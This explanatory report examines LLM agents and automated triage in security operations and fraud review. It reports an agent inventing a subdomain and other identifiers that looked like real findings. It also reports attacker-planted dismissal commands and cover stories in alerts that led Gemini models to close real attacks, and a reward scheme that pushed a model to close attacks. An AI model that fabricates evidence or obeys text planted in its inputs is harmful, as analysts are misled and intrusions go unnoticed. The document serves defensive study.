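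A genuine screenshot can also accompany a false claim. When the agent wrongly reported malware on the Windows computer, it had looked up the sample on VirusTotal, and a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but irrelevant. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault from a ten-ticket trial of an early version. The agent found relevant intelligence on eight tickets. On the other two, the model sometimes made up addresses, domain names or file identifiers and passed them to the lookup tools, which led to incorrect reports. An analyst can use a screenshot to confirm what a page showed, but still has to ask why the agent opened it.

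### What analysts knew about the network

A Cloudflare tunnel makes a computer on a private network reachable from the internet without giving it a public IP address. The default web address is four common words joined by hyphens, followed by trycloudflare.com. A student might use a tunnel to put a class project online, and attackers use tunnels to control compromised machines. One of the SOC's tickets, from 6 July 2026, is about traffic to such an address. It includes the name of a hacking group that uses the service and a request for the SOC to confirm that the activity is legitimate.

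The agent had no way to confirm it, and each of these alerts looked anomalous on its own, so the agent labelled them uncertain. Analysts closed 15 of them as benign, more than half of the 26 uncertain verdicts that they changed to benign. The analysts considered a tunnel ordinary on a university network where students run their own devices, but no log or service that the agent could search showed how common tunnels were there. The agent's hesitation was reasonable given the information it had, much as an analyst new to a site might hesitate over a customer's sale of a "drop table".

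Analysts also supplied missing information by hand on 12 tickets where the agent's tools failed to identify a device, a user or the content of the traffic. One analyst told the agent that nothing ending in the university's own domain was malicious.

The prompt could include a rule that tunnels are normal here, which would end the hesitation. But the same rule would help an attacker who used a tunnel on this network. Frequent innocent use makes an attack less likely but does not rule it out, and at the costs assumed earlier, an alert is worth investigating even if the chance of an attack is only one in 10,000. Nobody later checked whether the 15 closures were right. The alerts were also not all handled the same way, since an analyst once told the agent to change its report to recommend blocking trycloudflare.

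The researchers recorded only one case of fabricated evidence in the 108 tickets, also on a tunnel alert. The agent listed a suspicious subdomain in the usual tunnel format, but the name appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's result. When the agent called a tool incorrectly, as it did on two other tickets, the tool returned a visible error. But the invented subdomain looked exactly like a real finding, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

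### Analysts who rewrote the instructions

On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent the agent nothing after the opening request. If they wanted it to work differently, they could edit its system prompt, the standing instructions on the order of lookups, when to drop a line of inquiry, and how to lay out the report. They could also save several versions of the prompt and switch between them.

In the 55 tickets where drafts were produced with an analyst's own prompt, their median similarity to the final report was 98.2%. The median was 69.8% for the 38 tickets that used the original shared prompt and 94.2% for the 15 that used a revised shared prompt, though the revision changed only the layout.

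Much of the difference may therefore come from presentation. A draft that follows an analyst's preferred format needs fewer changes, so it scores higher even if the investigation behind it is no better. Analysts also chose which prompt to use, and those who wrote their own may have been the most enthusiastic users. The scores measure how much text an analyst kept, not why, so they cannot establish the paper's further claim that analysts became more comfortable trusting the agent's output as they shaped its behaviour.

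### How much time it saved

The researchers measured the time from loading a ticket into the agent to closing it. They had no record of when analysts started work on a ticket without the agent, so for comparison they asked the analysts how long the work took by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Own estimate without it | Saving the analyst reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
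| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

Banstola and colleagues report a time saving of 30% to 50%. The measured times include any interruptions, so they overstate the work, but the estimates and the reported savings both rely on memory. For A5, the measured median shows no clear saving unless most of the tickets were complex.

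The earlier trial had a better comparison, but it covered only eight tickets. The two researchers worked each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. They were faster with the agent on seven. The paper reports an average time saving of about 40%, while the total time fell from 105 minutes to 68, or 36%.

The time saved depended on whether the researchers worked a ticket first by hand or with the agent. On the four tickets they first worked by hand, the agent then cut the time by 56%. On the four where the agent came first, it was only 4% faster than the manual work that followed, because by then the researcher knew the case. Comparing only first attempts removes the effect of this familiarity, and gives about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, or 37% less time. However, this comparison uses different tickets for each method, and the people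 who timed the work had built the tool.

A2 said that the agent took over the boring procedural work and left time to go into more depth. This extra depth would be more valuable than closing tickets sooner, but the study did not measure whether the extra time led to better decisions.

### Language models in two other studies

Analysts at eSentire, a commercial security company, used a language model differently. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts there sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about computer commands, typically asking what a command found in the logs would do. Another 22% asked for help with wording, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

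Singh and colleagues infer that analysts would rather have evidence they can interpret than recommendations. They suggest that assistants should show log excerpts and other evidence by default, and leave out the verdict. The university results partly fit this, since analysts there kept the agent's evidence more often than its conclusions.

But the eSentire analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict, because it had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems and company policy barred them from giving it confidential data. The university's agent could search the logs and gave a verdict without being asked, and analysts kept that verdict two-thirds of the time. Finding out whether analysts prefer to be given a verdict would require giving them the same tool with and without one. Finding out whether the verdict helps would also require measuring accuracy, which the eSentire study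 did not do.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing a model alone with a model and a person together. The study of incident summaries involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, the summaries the model wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced factual errors. They report that when analysts worked with the model, the analysts could save effort and the summaries could be more readable and consistent.

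This is evidence for keeping a person involved in writing, although a good summary can still lead to a bad decision. The benefit also depends on the person doing some work. At the university, analysts filed 35 drafts essentially verbatim, so their contribution to the text was checking it. If an analyst skipped that check, the SOC filed a report written by the model alone.

### Were the analysts checking?

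High reuse could mean the drafts were good or analysts had stopped looking closely. Banstola and colleagues consider their observations reassuring because analysts were suspicious until they had screenshots, they changed verdicts and recommendations, and one caught the invented domain. Analysts also had a reason to be careful, because they were responsible for the reports and management had not officially approved the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

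However, analysts lowered the severity of the agent's verdict on 34 tickets and raised it on only two. They agreed with all 38 of its draft "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but any missed attack would be among those tickets, and the analysts' agreement is weak evidence that there was none because they had just read the agent's draft.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that assesses suspicious emails, in a controlled experiment with 167 professional analysts. Some of the agent's verdicts were deliberately wrong. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts working without it. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes. Analysts can therefore be sceptical when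 an agent flags a threat, as the university's analysts clearly were, and still be too ready to believe it when it finds none. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft's participants were judging emails and had learned in advance that about 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

Analysts in the university study chose which tickets to give the agent and may have favoured those they expected it to handle well, which adds to the uncertainty. They closed 24 of the 108 tickets, or 22%, as malicious, a far larger share than in the raw alert queues described earlier. The researchers who built the agent also interpreted the results, which the paper lists as a limitation.

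Heavy use does show that the agent fitted the work, which is an achievement. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier tool with built-in explanations, which analysts seldom used and which did not improve their accuracy. By the final two weeks of the university study, A2 said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using the researchers' name for the agent.

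No one worked the same tickets without the agent, and no one independently established the right verdicts. The study therefore cannot show whether the university's analysts became more accurate, or whether analyst and agent together did better than either would have done alone. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring outside analysts to redo some of the tickets. The 38 that both the agent and the analyst called benign would be the most useful to start with, provided that the outside analysts did not see the drafts.

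## Closing security alerts without an analyst

The university's agent could look things up but not act, and an analyst took responsibility for every ticket. Other security software acts on its own. It may close an alert as harmless, so that no analyst reads it, or classify activity as an ongoing attack and contain it, for example by disabling a user's account. Microsoft's security suite, Defender, does both.

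### What Microsoft's software does alone

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent runs whenever an alert of a supported type arrives. It is the phishing agent from Bono's trial, which the company has extended to some alerts about cloud services and user accounts. According to Microsoft, the agent labels and resolves alerts it classifies as false positives, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the threat as real. It records its reasons in both cases. An analyst who disagrees can change the label, and for email alerts can also write a correction for the agent to apply to similar messages.

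Reversing a closure is therefore simple, provided somebody notices that it was wrong. Microsoft's documentation for the agent gives no confidence threshold for closing an alert and no error rate. The agent resolves false positives, which Microsoft states make up more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations. In Bono's trial, analysts still had to judge the emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, and they caught about half of them. Once the agent has resolved such an email, an analyst has little reason to open it.

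Defender's containment feature, automatic attack disruption, combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident. It identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls and cuts them off without waiting for approval. It can stop a device from communicating with others, disable an account or, in a preview version, isolate a device from almost everything except the security services.

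Microsoft reports a "confidence level" of at least 99% for containment, meaning its detectors' precision on production data. This vendor figure implies that, on average, at most one containment in a hundred is wrong. It is not the probability that a particular laptop is compromised, and it does not measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

Microsoft accepts a lower standard when a person reads the result. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that searches incidents for attacker activity that other detectors missed. Over 120 days of live use, its new alerts had a precision of 80.1%, based on customer feedback. The lower standard is sensible because a wrong alert wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a wrong containment can stop somebody's work.

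An analyst can undo a containment by selecting the device or account in the incident's diagram and releasing it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. The analyst can also find the action in a history list and choose Undo. Administrators can exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses beforehand, but Microsoft advises against this because exemptions weaken the protection.

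### Fast attacks and unread queues

An intruder usually starts with one account or machine and then moves to others. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, cites 2023 data from the security company CrowdStrike in which this took 79 minutes on average and about seven minutes in the fastest cases. It also cites a test in which an automated attack tool gained full privileges in about 60 seconds. At the university, analysts took a median of 8 to 21 minutes to close a ticket even with the agent's help. A person who has to approve containment will often be too late to stop an attack that spreads in seven minutes.

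Acting early also makes sense under the cost rule. Suppose that a delay lets an intrusion succeed at the 500,000 cost assumed earlier, and that wrongly disabling an employee's account costs 2,000 in lost work. Disabling the account is then worthwhile once the chance of an attack passes 2,000/502,000, or about 0.4%. On these figures a 99% standard is far too cautious, and any attack judged less than 99% certain continues until a person handles it.

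Most alerts are less urgent, but many get no attention at all. Large companies receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, according to *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026). Citing a 2025 SANS survey, Fuchs reports that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep up and that many organisations leave nearly half their alerts uninvestigated. The SANS Institute, which published the paper with sponsorship from TandemTrace, calculates that handling 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would require nearly 94 analysts working without breaks.

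Vendors of AI triage report similar problems, though their figures differ widely. Dropzone AI found that 55% of alerts are never investigated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert (Kelly, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, 2026). Prophet Security's survey of 250 security professionals found that 28% of alerts go uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, 2026). Both companies profit from the impression that people cannot cope, but even 28% is a large share.

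Ndichu and colleagues describe how overloaded analysts write blanket rules that suppress whole types of alert, or skim the queue by severity. So the realistic alternative to a model that closes alerts is often a crude rule or leaving alerts unread.

### A worked example

Suppose that 6 of a day's 3,000 alerts are real attacks, and that analysts have time to read 1,500 alerts and recognise 90% of the real attacks they read. If they read a random half, they find 6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.7 attacks on average. Suppose instead that a system screens every alert first, closing most of the harmless ones but also wrongly closing a share m of the real ones. The analysts then read the rest and find 6 × (1 − m) × 0.9 attacks, or about 4.3 if m is 20%.

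| What happens to the 3,000 alerts | Attacks found, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Analysts read a random half | 2.7 |
| The system wrongly closes half of the real ones, and analysts read what is left | 2.7 |
| The system wrongly closes 20% of the real ones, and analysts read what is left | 4.3 |
| The same, and analysts use their spare time to read closed alerts at random | 4.8 |

The last row assumes that the system closes 90% of the harmless alerts. That leaves the team about 300 alerts to read and enough time to check nearly 1,200 of the closed ones. If the team does those checks, the system beats the random half as long as it closes a smaller share of the real alerts than of the harmless ones, which any better-than-chance system does.

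This is a strong argument for letting software read the whole queue, but a weaker one for letting it close alerts. A system that can pick out alerts to close can usually rank them instead, and analysts who read the 1,500 highest-ranked alerts would see the 300 or so from the example and the next 1,200 most suspicious. Closing alerts saves analysts time, but they catch the extra attacks because they read the most suspicious alerts first.

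### How many attacks the software closes

In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 respondents, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

Vendors tend to publish how many alerts their software closes. Stellar Cyber announced in the summer of 2026 that its triage system had analysed 138,475 alerts in trials. The system closed 64% as false positives, escalated 15% to analysts and filed the rest as informational. The company says analysts and the AI almost always agree. Like accuracy, agreement is a poor measure when attacks are rare. At the rate in the large SOC described earlier, the trials would have included about 14 attacks, and a system that closed all 14 could still be correct on about 99.99% of alerts.

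The result depends most on m, the share of real attacks that the system closes. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of an agent that investigates security incidents, m was only 3%, or 14 of 475 real incidents. The agent also correctly rejected 73% of the 319 false ones. The paper gives a detection rate of 85% to 90% for experienced analysts who are short of time, but that range comes from general operational data, not the same cases. In the worked example, an m of 3% would bring the number of attacks found to 5.2. However, about 60% of the test's cases were real, a far higher share than in a working SOC's queue.

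*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found that a model closed all the alerts for a much higher share of detected attacks. The study simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 26 types of attack hidden among about 415,000 events a day. In one two-day run, detection software raised alerts for 39 of 73 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 then read each alert and could close it. False alerts fell from 33 a day to about 3, but Gemini also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), removing them from the analysts' queue. A smaller Gemini model did the same for 17 (44%).

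In the worked example, these rates give 3.7 and 3.0 attacks found, still slightly better than reading a random half of the alerts. But Canale's queue held only about 76 alerts a day, which two analysts could read in full at ten minutes per alert. A team with so few alerts would be worse off with a model that closes a third of the attacks. Whether automatic closing helps therefore depends as much on the length of the queue as on the model.

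Researchers have also tried setting a fixed limit on missed attacks and closing as many alerts as possible within it. *REFINE* (2026) revises an agent's instructions over several rounds and rejects any revision that leads the agent to miss a real threat. The agent missed none in four scenarios, and its accuracy in one of them rose from 22% to 91%. These results come from the same alerts used to refine the instructions, so they are weak evidence of how well the method handles new attacks.

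### Attackers who adapt

An alert often contains text that the attacker chose, such as a file name or the wording of an email, and a model that reads the alert reads this text too. Canale found that planted commands to dismiss the alert rarely worked, and that plausible innocent explanations worked better. When a simulated attacker could see the verdict and try again, the smaller Gemini model closed 22% of the targeted attacks at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% at the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure. These figures exclude attacks that the models closed without any planted text.

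Human analysts also fall for cover stories, but the next analyst may not repeat the mistake. The smaller model gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts when Canale ran it twice, so an attacker who finds an explanation that works on such a model can expect it to work again. Ndichu and colleagues list resistance to this kind of manipulation among the persistent gaps in research on alert screening.

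Models can wrongly close alerts about new kinds of attack even without deception. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts and tested it on attack types it had never seen, and it wrongly closed 36% of those alerts. Canale then trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and the share rose to between 43% and 86% in all six runs. More training on labelled alerts lowered the share to 13%.

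The points system may explain the difference. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned 0.5 for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a false alarm there. If p is the chance of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and review earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher when p is below 40%. At the costs assumed for the payroll login, the break-even chance of an attack was about 0.01%. Canale offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, and a fivefold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

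### When containment goes wrong

In the spring of 2025, an employee at one organisation entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes Defender responded correctly by disabling the account, forcing a password reset and restricting logins on several devices. The organisation's analysts did not realise that Defender had done this. They mistook the growing number of restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

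The example comes from *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper at the SANS Institute. Enriquez also tested whether an attacker could trigger containment on purpose. In a laboratory network with 18 user accounts, simulated hostile activity led Defender to disable all of them, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain. Administrators can't easily undo containment when their own accounts are disabled, unless they have kept one that the software cannot disable.

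The 0.4% threshold assumed that a mistake stops one employee from working. If a wrong containment shut down the whole business at a cost of 500,000, as much as the intrusion itself, the threshold would be 50%. A sensible limit therefore depends on which accounts, and how many, the software may disable at once.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should leave the feature on, because even a few extra minutes can let an attacker do significant damage. It recommended exempting selected users and devices where operations require it. One laboratory test cannot show how often attackers succeed with this method in practice, and the average company probably loses more to slow responses than to responses that attackers provoke. Companies can also address the problem fairly easily by exempting a few emergency accounts and making sure that analysts can quickly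 see what the software has done.

### Checking what the system closed

People usually notice a wrong containment quickly, because somebody cannot log in. A wrong closure goes unnoticed at least until the attacker does something visible, so a team has to review closed alerts to learn how often its system closes alerts about real attacks.

Random checks are a slow way to find real attacks that the system has closed. In the worked example, the system closes about 2,700 alerts a day, of which 1.2 on average are real. Analysts who check 100 a day, which takes nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each, will find a real attack about once every 25 days. In that time the system will have closed 30. Analysts would find one every two days if their employer kept the whole team and they spent all the freed time on checking, but that time won't be available if the employer bought the system to cut staff.

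Testing with planted attacks is faster than random checks. If a team runs 30 rehearsed attacks through the system and it closes none, its true rate of wrongly closing attacks is probably below 10%, since a system with a 10% rate would pass this test only about 4% of the time. But a team can rehearse only attacks it has thought of. Canale's best complete system found around 60% of attacks in general, but 17% of those of types not used to tune it. A team therefore needs both methods, and it can catch more errors with the random checks by drawing more of them from the alerts the system was least sure about.

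Vuksan (2026) uses the breach of the software company 3CX to argue, in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, that quick AI verdicts need stronger evidence. Vuksan also wants buyers to test an agent before it closes any alerts. Testing beforehand is sensible but does not replace later checks, because the network and the attackers change.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the junior analyst

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, sets out the classic argument about what automation leaves to people. It deals mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching a machine is out of practice when it fails. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, which require more skill.

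People are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited evidence that they cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. The operator also has to judge whether the machine's decisions are correct, even though the company installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they learned through years of manual work, and their successors will not have that experience.

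Junior analysts learn what is normal on a network by closing harmless alerts. This is how a team learns, for example, that one client goes quiet on Fridays. The university's managers let only experienced analysts use the agent, and those analysts had learned the work by hand. If software closes the routine alerts from a junior's first day, the SOC may have nobody experienced enough to use the agent a few years later.

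The comparison with plants and aircraft has limits. An analyst usually has time to look something up or ask a colleague, unlike a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected. In the worked example, filtering also raises the share of real attacks in the queue from one in 500 alerts to about one in 60, so juniors would get more practice with attacks and less with harmless activity. Rapid7 (2026), a security company presenting a survey of 500 professionals by the research firm Omdia, lists eroding analyst skills among the real risks of AI in the SOC, but this is a concern rather than a measured effect.

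One remedy would be to have junior analysts do the random checks without seeing the system's verdict until they have reached their own. They would learn what harmless activity looks like, and the SOC would get an independent estimate of the system's errors.

### Matching autonomy to the stakes

Under proposals for tiered autonomy, software acts alone where mistakes would do little harm, and a person must be involved where they would do serious harm. Mohsin and colleagues assign each task to one of their five levels according to its complexity, its importance to the business and the trust that the decision requires. They illustrated the scheme in a simulated SOC with an assistant based on ChatGPT and reported a lighter workload for analysts. The demonstration shows that the scheme can run, but not whether it prevents more harm than a single rule for every task would.

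Microsoft's products already use a form of tiered approval. The triage agent resolves false alarms by itself, but when it finds a malicious email, an analyst has to approve the clean-up. These tiers are based on how much an action disrupts, and closing an alert disrupts nothing. They might be reversed if they were based on the harm a mistake can do, since wrongly closing an alert can leave an intruder in the network for months, which is worse than the nuisance of a wrongly deleted email.

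Canale's simulation is a better test because it limits which alerts the model can close. A fixed policy sends rare and severe signals to analysts, along with every alert above a set risk score. The model gets only the rest, and can close an alert only if it reports at least 90% confidence. In three simulated runs, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 cut false alerts from about 18 a day to 6 without losing any of the 25 attacks that depended on its decisions. An attacker who kept adapting cover stories failed to get any of seven attacks closed. In three fresh runs, however, the model lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it.

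## Fraud review: do explanations help the analyst?

Fraud teams also divide their cases between software and people. At one large online retailer, a random forest scores each card payment from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. Software approves payments that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and refuses those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the payments in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules flag. About 15% of the payments they review are fraudulent, according to Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*.

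For each payment, the analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the location of the shopper's internet connection, the device type, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, refuse it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

The model is least certain about the payments in this band, so a score of 560 alone does not help the analyst much. Fraud software therefore often adds an explanation of the score. Researchers have tested such explanations twice on this retailer's payments, with the same three analysts, and reached different conclusions.

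### What a feature attribution shows

The usual explanation is a feature attribution, which lists how much each input raised or lowered the score. Suppose someone orders a $600 phone from an account opened that day, for delivery to an address never used with the card. The model gives the order a score of 560, while the average payment scores 400. If only the account's age and the new address matter, the attribution has to divide the 160-point difference between them.

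SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) does this with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It first calculates what the model would predict with each combination of facts.

| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 400 |
| New address only | 460 |
| New account only | 440 |
| Both | 560 |

The address adds 60 points if it comes first and 120 if it comes second, an average of 90. The account adds 40 if it comes first and 100 if it comes second, an average of 70. The analyst would therefore see "new shipping address, +90" and "account opened today, +70", which add up to the 160 points. With more facts, SHAP averages over every possible order in the same way.

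A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other payments and averages the resulting scores. The number of input combinations doubles with every added input, and this retailer's model has 111 inputs, which makes far too many combinations to try. A version called TreeSHAP avoids having to try them all by using the structure of the decision trees.

LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes thousands of altered copies of the payment and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. A third method, TreeInterpreter, follows the payment through each decision tree. Whenever a question in the tree uses an input, the method credits that input with the resulting change in the prediction.

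The methods often give different reasons for the same score. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared the six features each method ranked as most important for every payment. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features on average, but LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME's explanations were also repetitive, with one feature appearing in about 90% of them.

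Even an accurate attribution explains only the model's score. The payment could still be legitimate if, for example, the phone is a birthday present going to a new address. The screenshots that persuaded the university's security analysts were evidence about the case itself, whereas a list of score contributions mostly repeats facts the fraud analyst can already see.

### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested these three methods with three professional analysts. The analysts first judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. They then judged 300 payments for each explanation method, using the data, the score and the explanation. All the payments came from the review band, but the researchers selected them so that half were fraudulent.

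| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

With the score alone, analysts were faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, barely better than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy. The evidence for both effects is weak. A drop this large would happen by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), and the gains from explanations were not statistically significant.

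The sample was also a poor match for the analysts' normal work. Most payments they review are legitimate, so they are right to approve most of them, but only half the payments in the sample were legitimate. The accuracy measure also treated wrongly refusing a customer and missing a fraud as equally serious, and the analysts could not escalate a payment they were unsure about.

### The repeat with realistic conditions

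Amarasinghe and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and payments they had not seen before. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the real review band, and the analysts could escalate. They judged 500 payments under each of seven conditions.

Two conditions used placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random from the model's inputs. The other listed facts with no connection to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4, and marked each at random as raising or lowering the risk. If analysts did as well with these as with genuine explanations, any benefit from the genuine ones did not come from their content.

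| What analysts saw | Mean time (seconds) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
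| With random features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

(Regret is the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, so lower is better.)

The score reduced the mean decision time by 28 seconds and raised accuracy by almost six percentage points, whereas it had lowered accuracy in the first experiment. About 22 of the 28 seconds came from fewer escalations, which fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalated payment and assumed that the senior analyst would decide it correctly. The analysts' own reviews were only about six seconds shorter.

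None of the explanation methods significantly improved any measure of decision quality compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per payment. The six-second delay with LIME could have been due to chance.

### Why accuracy rose but regret barely moved

As with security alerts, accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any of the seven conditions. The repeat study instead relied on Percent Dollar Regret, which compares the revenue lost through wrong decisions with the revenue from deciding every payment correctly.

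The measure sets the costs as multiples of an order's value:

- Approving an honest order earns 4 times its value, once for the sale and 3 times for the customer's expected future orders.
- Refusing an honest order loses 0.8 times its value. The customer has an assumed 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of leaving for good, so the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.
- Approving a fraudulent order loses 3 times its value, to cover the goods, card-company charges, and the risk of penalties and further fraud.
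- Refusing a fraudulent order neither earns nor loses anything.

The formula is then

regret = (0.8 × value of honest orders refused + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest orders).

In a batch of 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, perfect decisions would earn 4 × $8,500 = $34,000. At the error rates in the table, analysts with only the data would refuse about 16 honest orders and approve 8 frauds. They would be right 76% of the time, with a regret of (16 × $80 + 8 × $300)/$34,000, or 10.8%. With the score, they would refuse about 10 honest orders and still approve 8 frauds. Accuracy would rise to 82%, but regret would fall only to 9.4%.

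All six corrected mistakes are refusals of honest customers, which cost $80 each. If the analysts had instead caught six more frauds, accuracy would also have risen to 82%, but regret would have fallen to 5.5%. The real figures differ a little because orders vary in value. The measured drop from 9.5% to 8.9% was not statistically significant.

The researchers chose these costs after the experiment, based on sales data and conversations with the analysts. They also tried other values, including missed-fraud costs from one to six times the order's value. Regret did not differ significantly between the conditions under any combination.

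By this measure the analysts were still useful. In the example, approving everything would produce a regret of 13.2%, although that comparison leaves out the analysts' wages. The study did not report how well the model would have done if it had decided the review band by itself, so it cannot show whether the analysts and the model together did better than the model alone.

### Confident analysts and placebo explanations

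Some explanations made analysts more confident in their decisions. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, though the TreeSHAP increase was not significant. They also rated the available information higher when it included a genuine explanation.

The analysts could tell that the placebo explanations were poor, and rated the information as worse than when they had only the data, even though the same data were still on the screen. Yet their decisions were about as good with the placebos as with the genuine explanations. A company that decided by asking its analysts whether they liked the genuine explanations would have bought a feature that slowed them down without measurably improving their decisions.

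The three analysts said in interviews afterwards that they had used the explanations differently. One used them to find data worth examining. Another stopped using them when they did not make sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read them carefully and checked them against the data. Checking is sensible, but it takes time and, in this task, usually leads to facts the analyst would have looked at anyway.

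The evidence that explanations did not help is stronger than the evidence that they did no harm. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and around 40% with genuine explanations. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the difference is seven or eight cases and could be chance. But a test this small could also easily fail to detect a real increase in missed fraud.

The experiment had other limits. The retailer's partner had only three analysts available, so the researchers could randomly assign payments to conditions, but not people. The conditions also ran in a fixed order: data only, then the score, then the explanations, then the placebos. Practice may therefore explain part of the score's benefit. It cannot easily explain why the analysts slowed down when they began seeing explanations, because they had more practice by then. The analysts also received no feedback on their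 decisions. They would get it in their normal work, and it might teach them when an explanation is useful.

### A larger test of SHAP

The explanation methods in both experiments date from 2018 or earlier. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley method with 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. The versions differ in how they fill in a missing input. For example, one sets it to zero and another draws it from similar cases. Participants made 3,735 reviews across five datasets, including one of real payments. Each person saw cases with and without explanations in random order.

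No version reliably improved accuracy. Three raised the odds that participants reported higher confidence by about 50%, after adjusting for case difficulty. The paper describes this as a risk of automation bias. That worry is reasonable, but extra confidence is harmful only if it stops people from checking or escalating. The three analysts in the repeat escalated no less often when they felt surer.

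The study also compared people's reactions with the technical scores researchers use to rank explanations, such as how few features an explanation relies on. These scores did not predict which explanations people found clear. People tended to be less confident when an explanation concentrated on fewer features, contrary to the usual assumption that short lists are easier to use.

This larger study removes the worry that the earlier result was specific to three people or to the order of the conditions. However, it shares authors with both earlier experiments, so it is not fully independent, and it tested only feature attributions.

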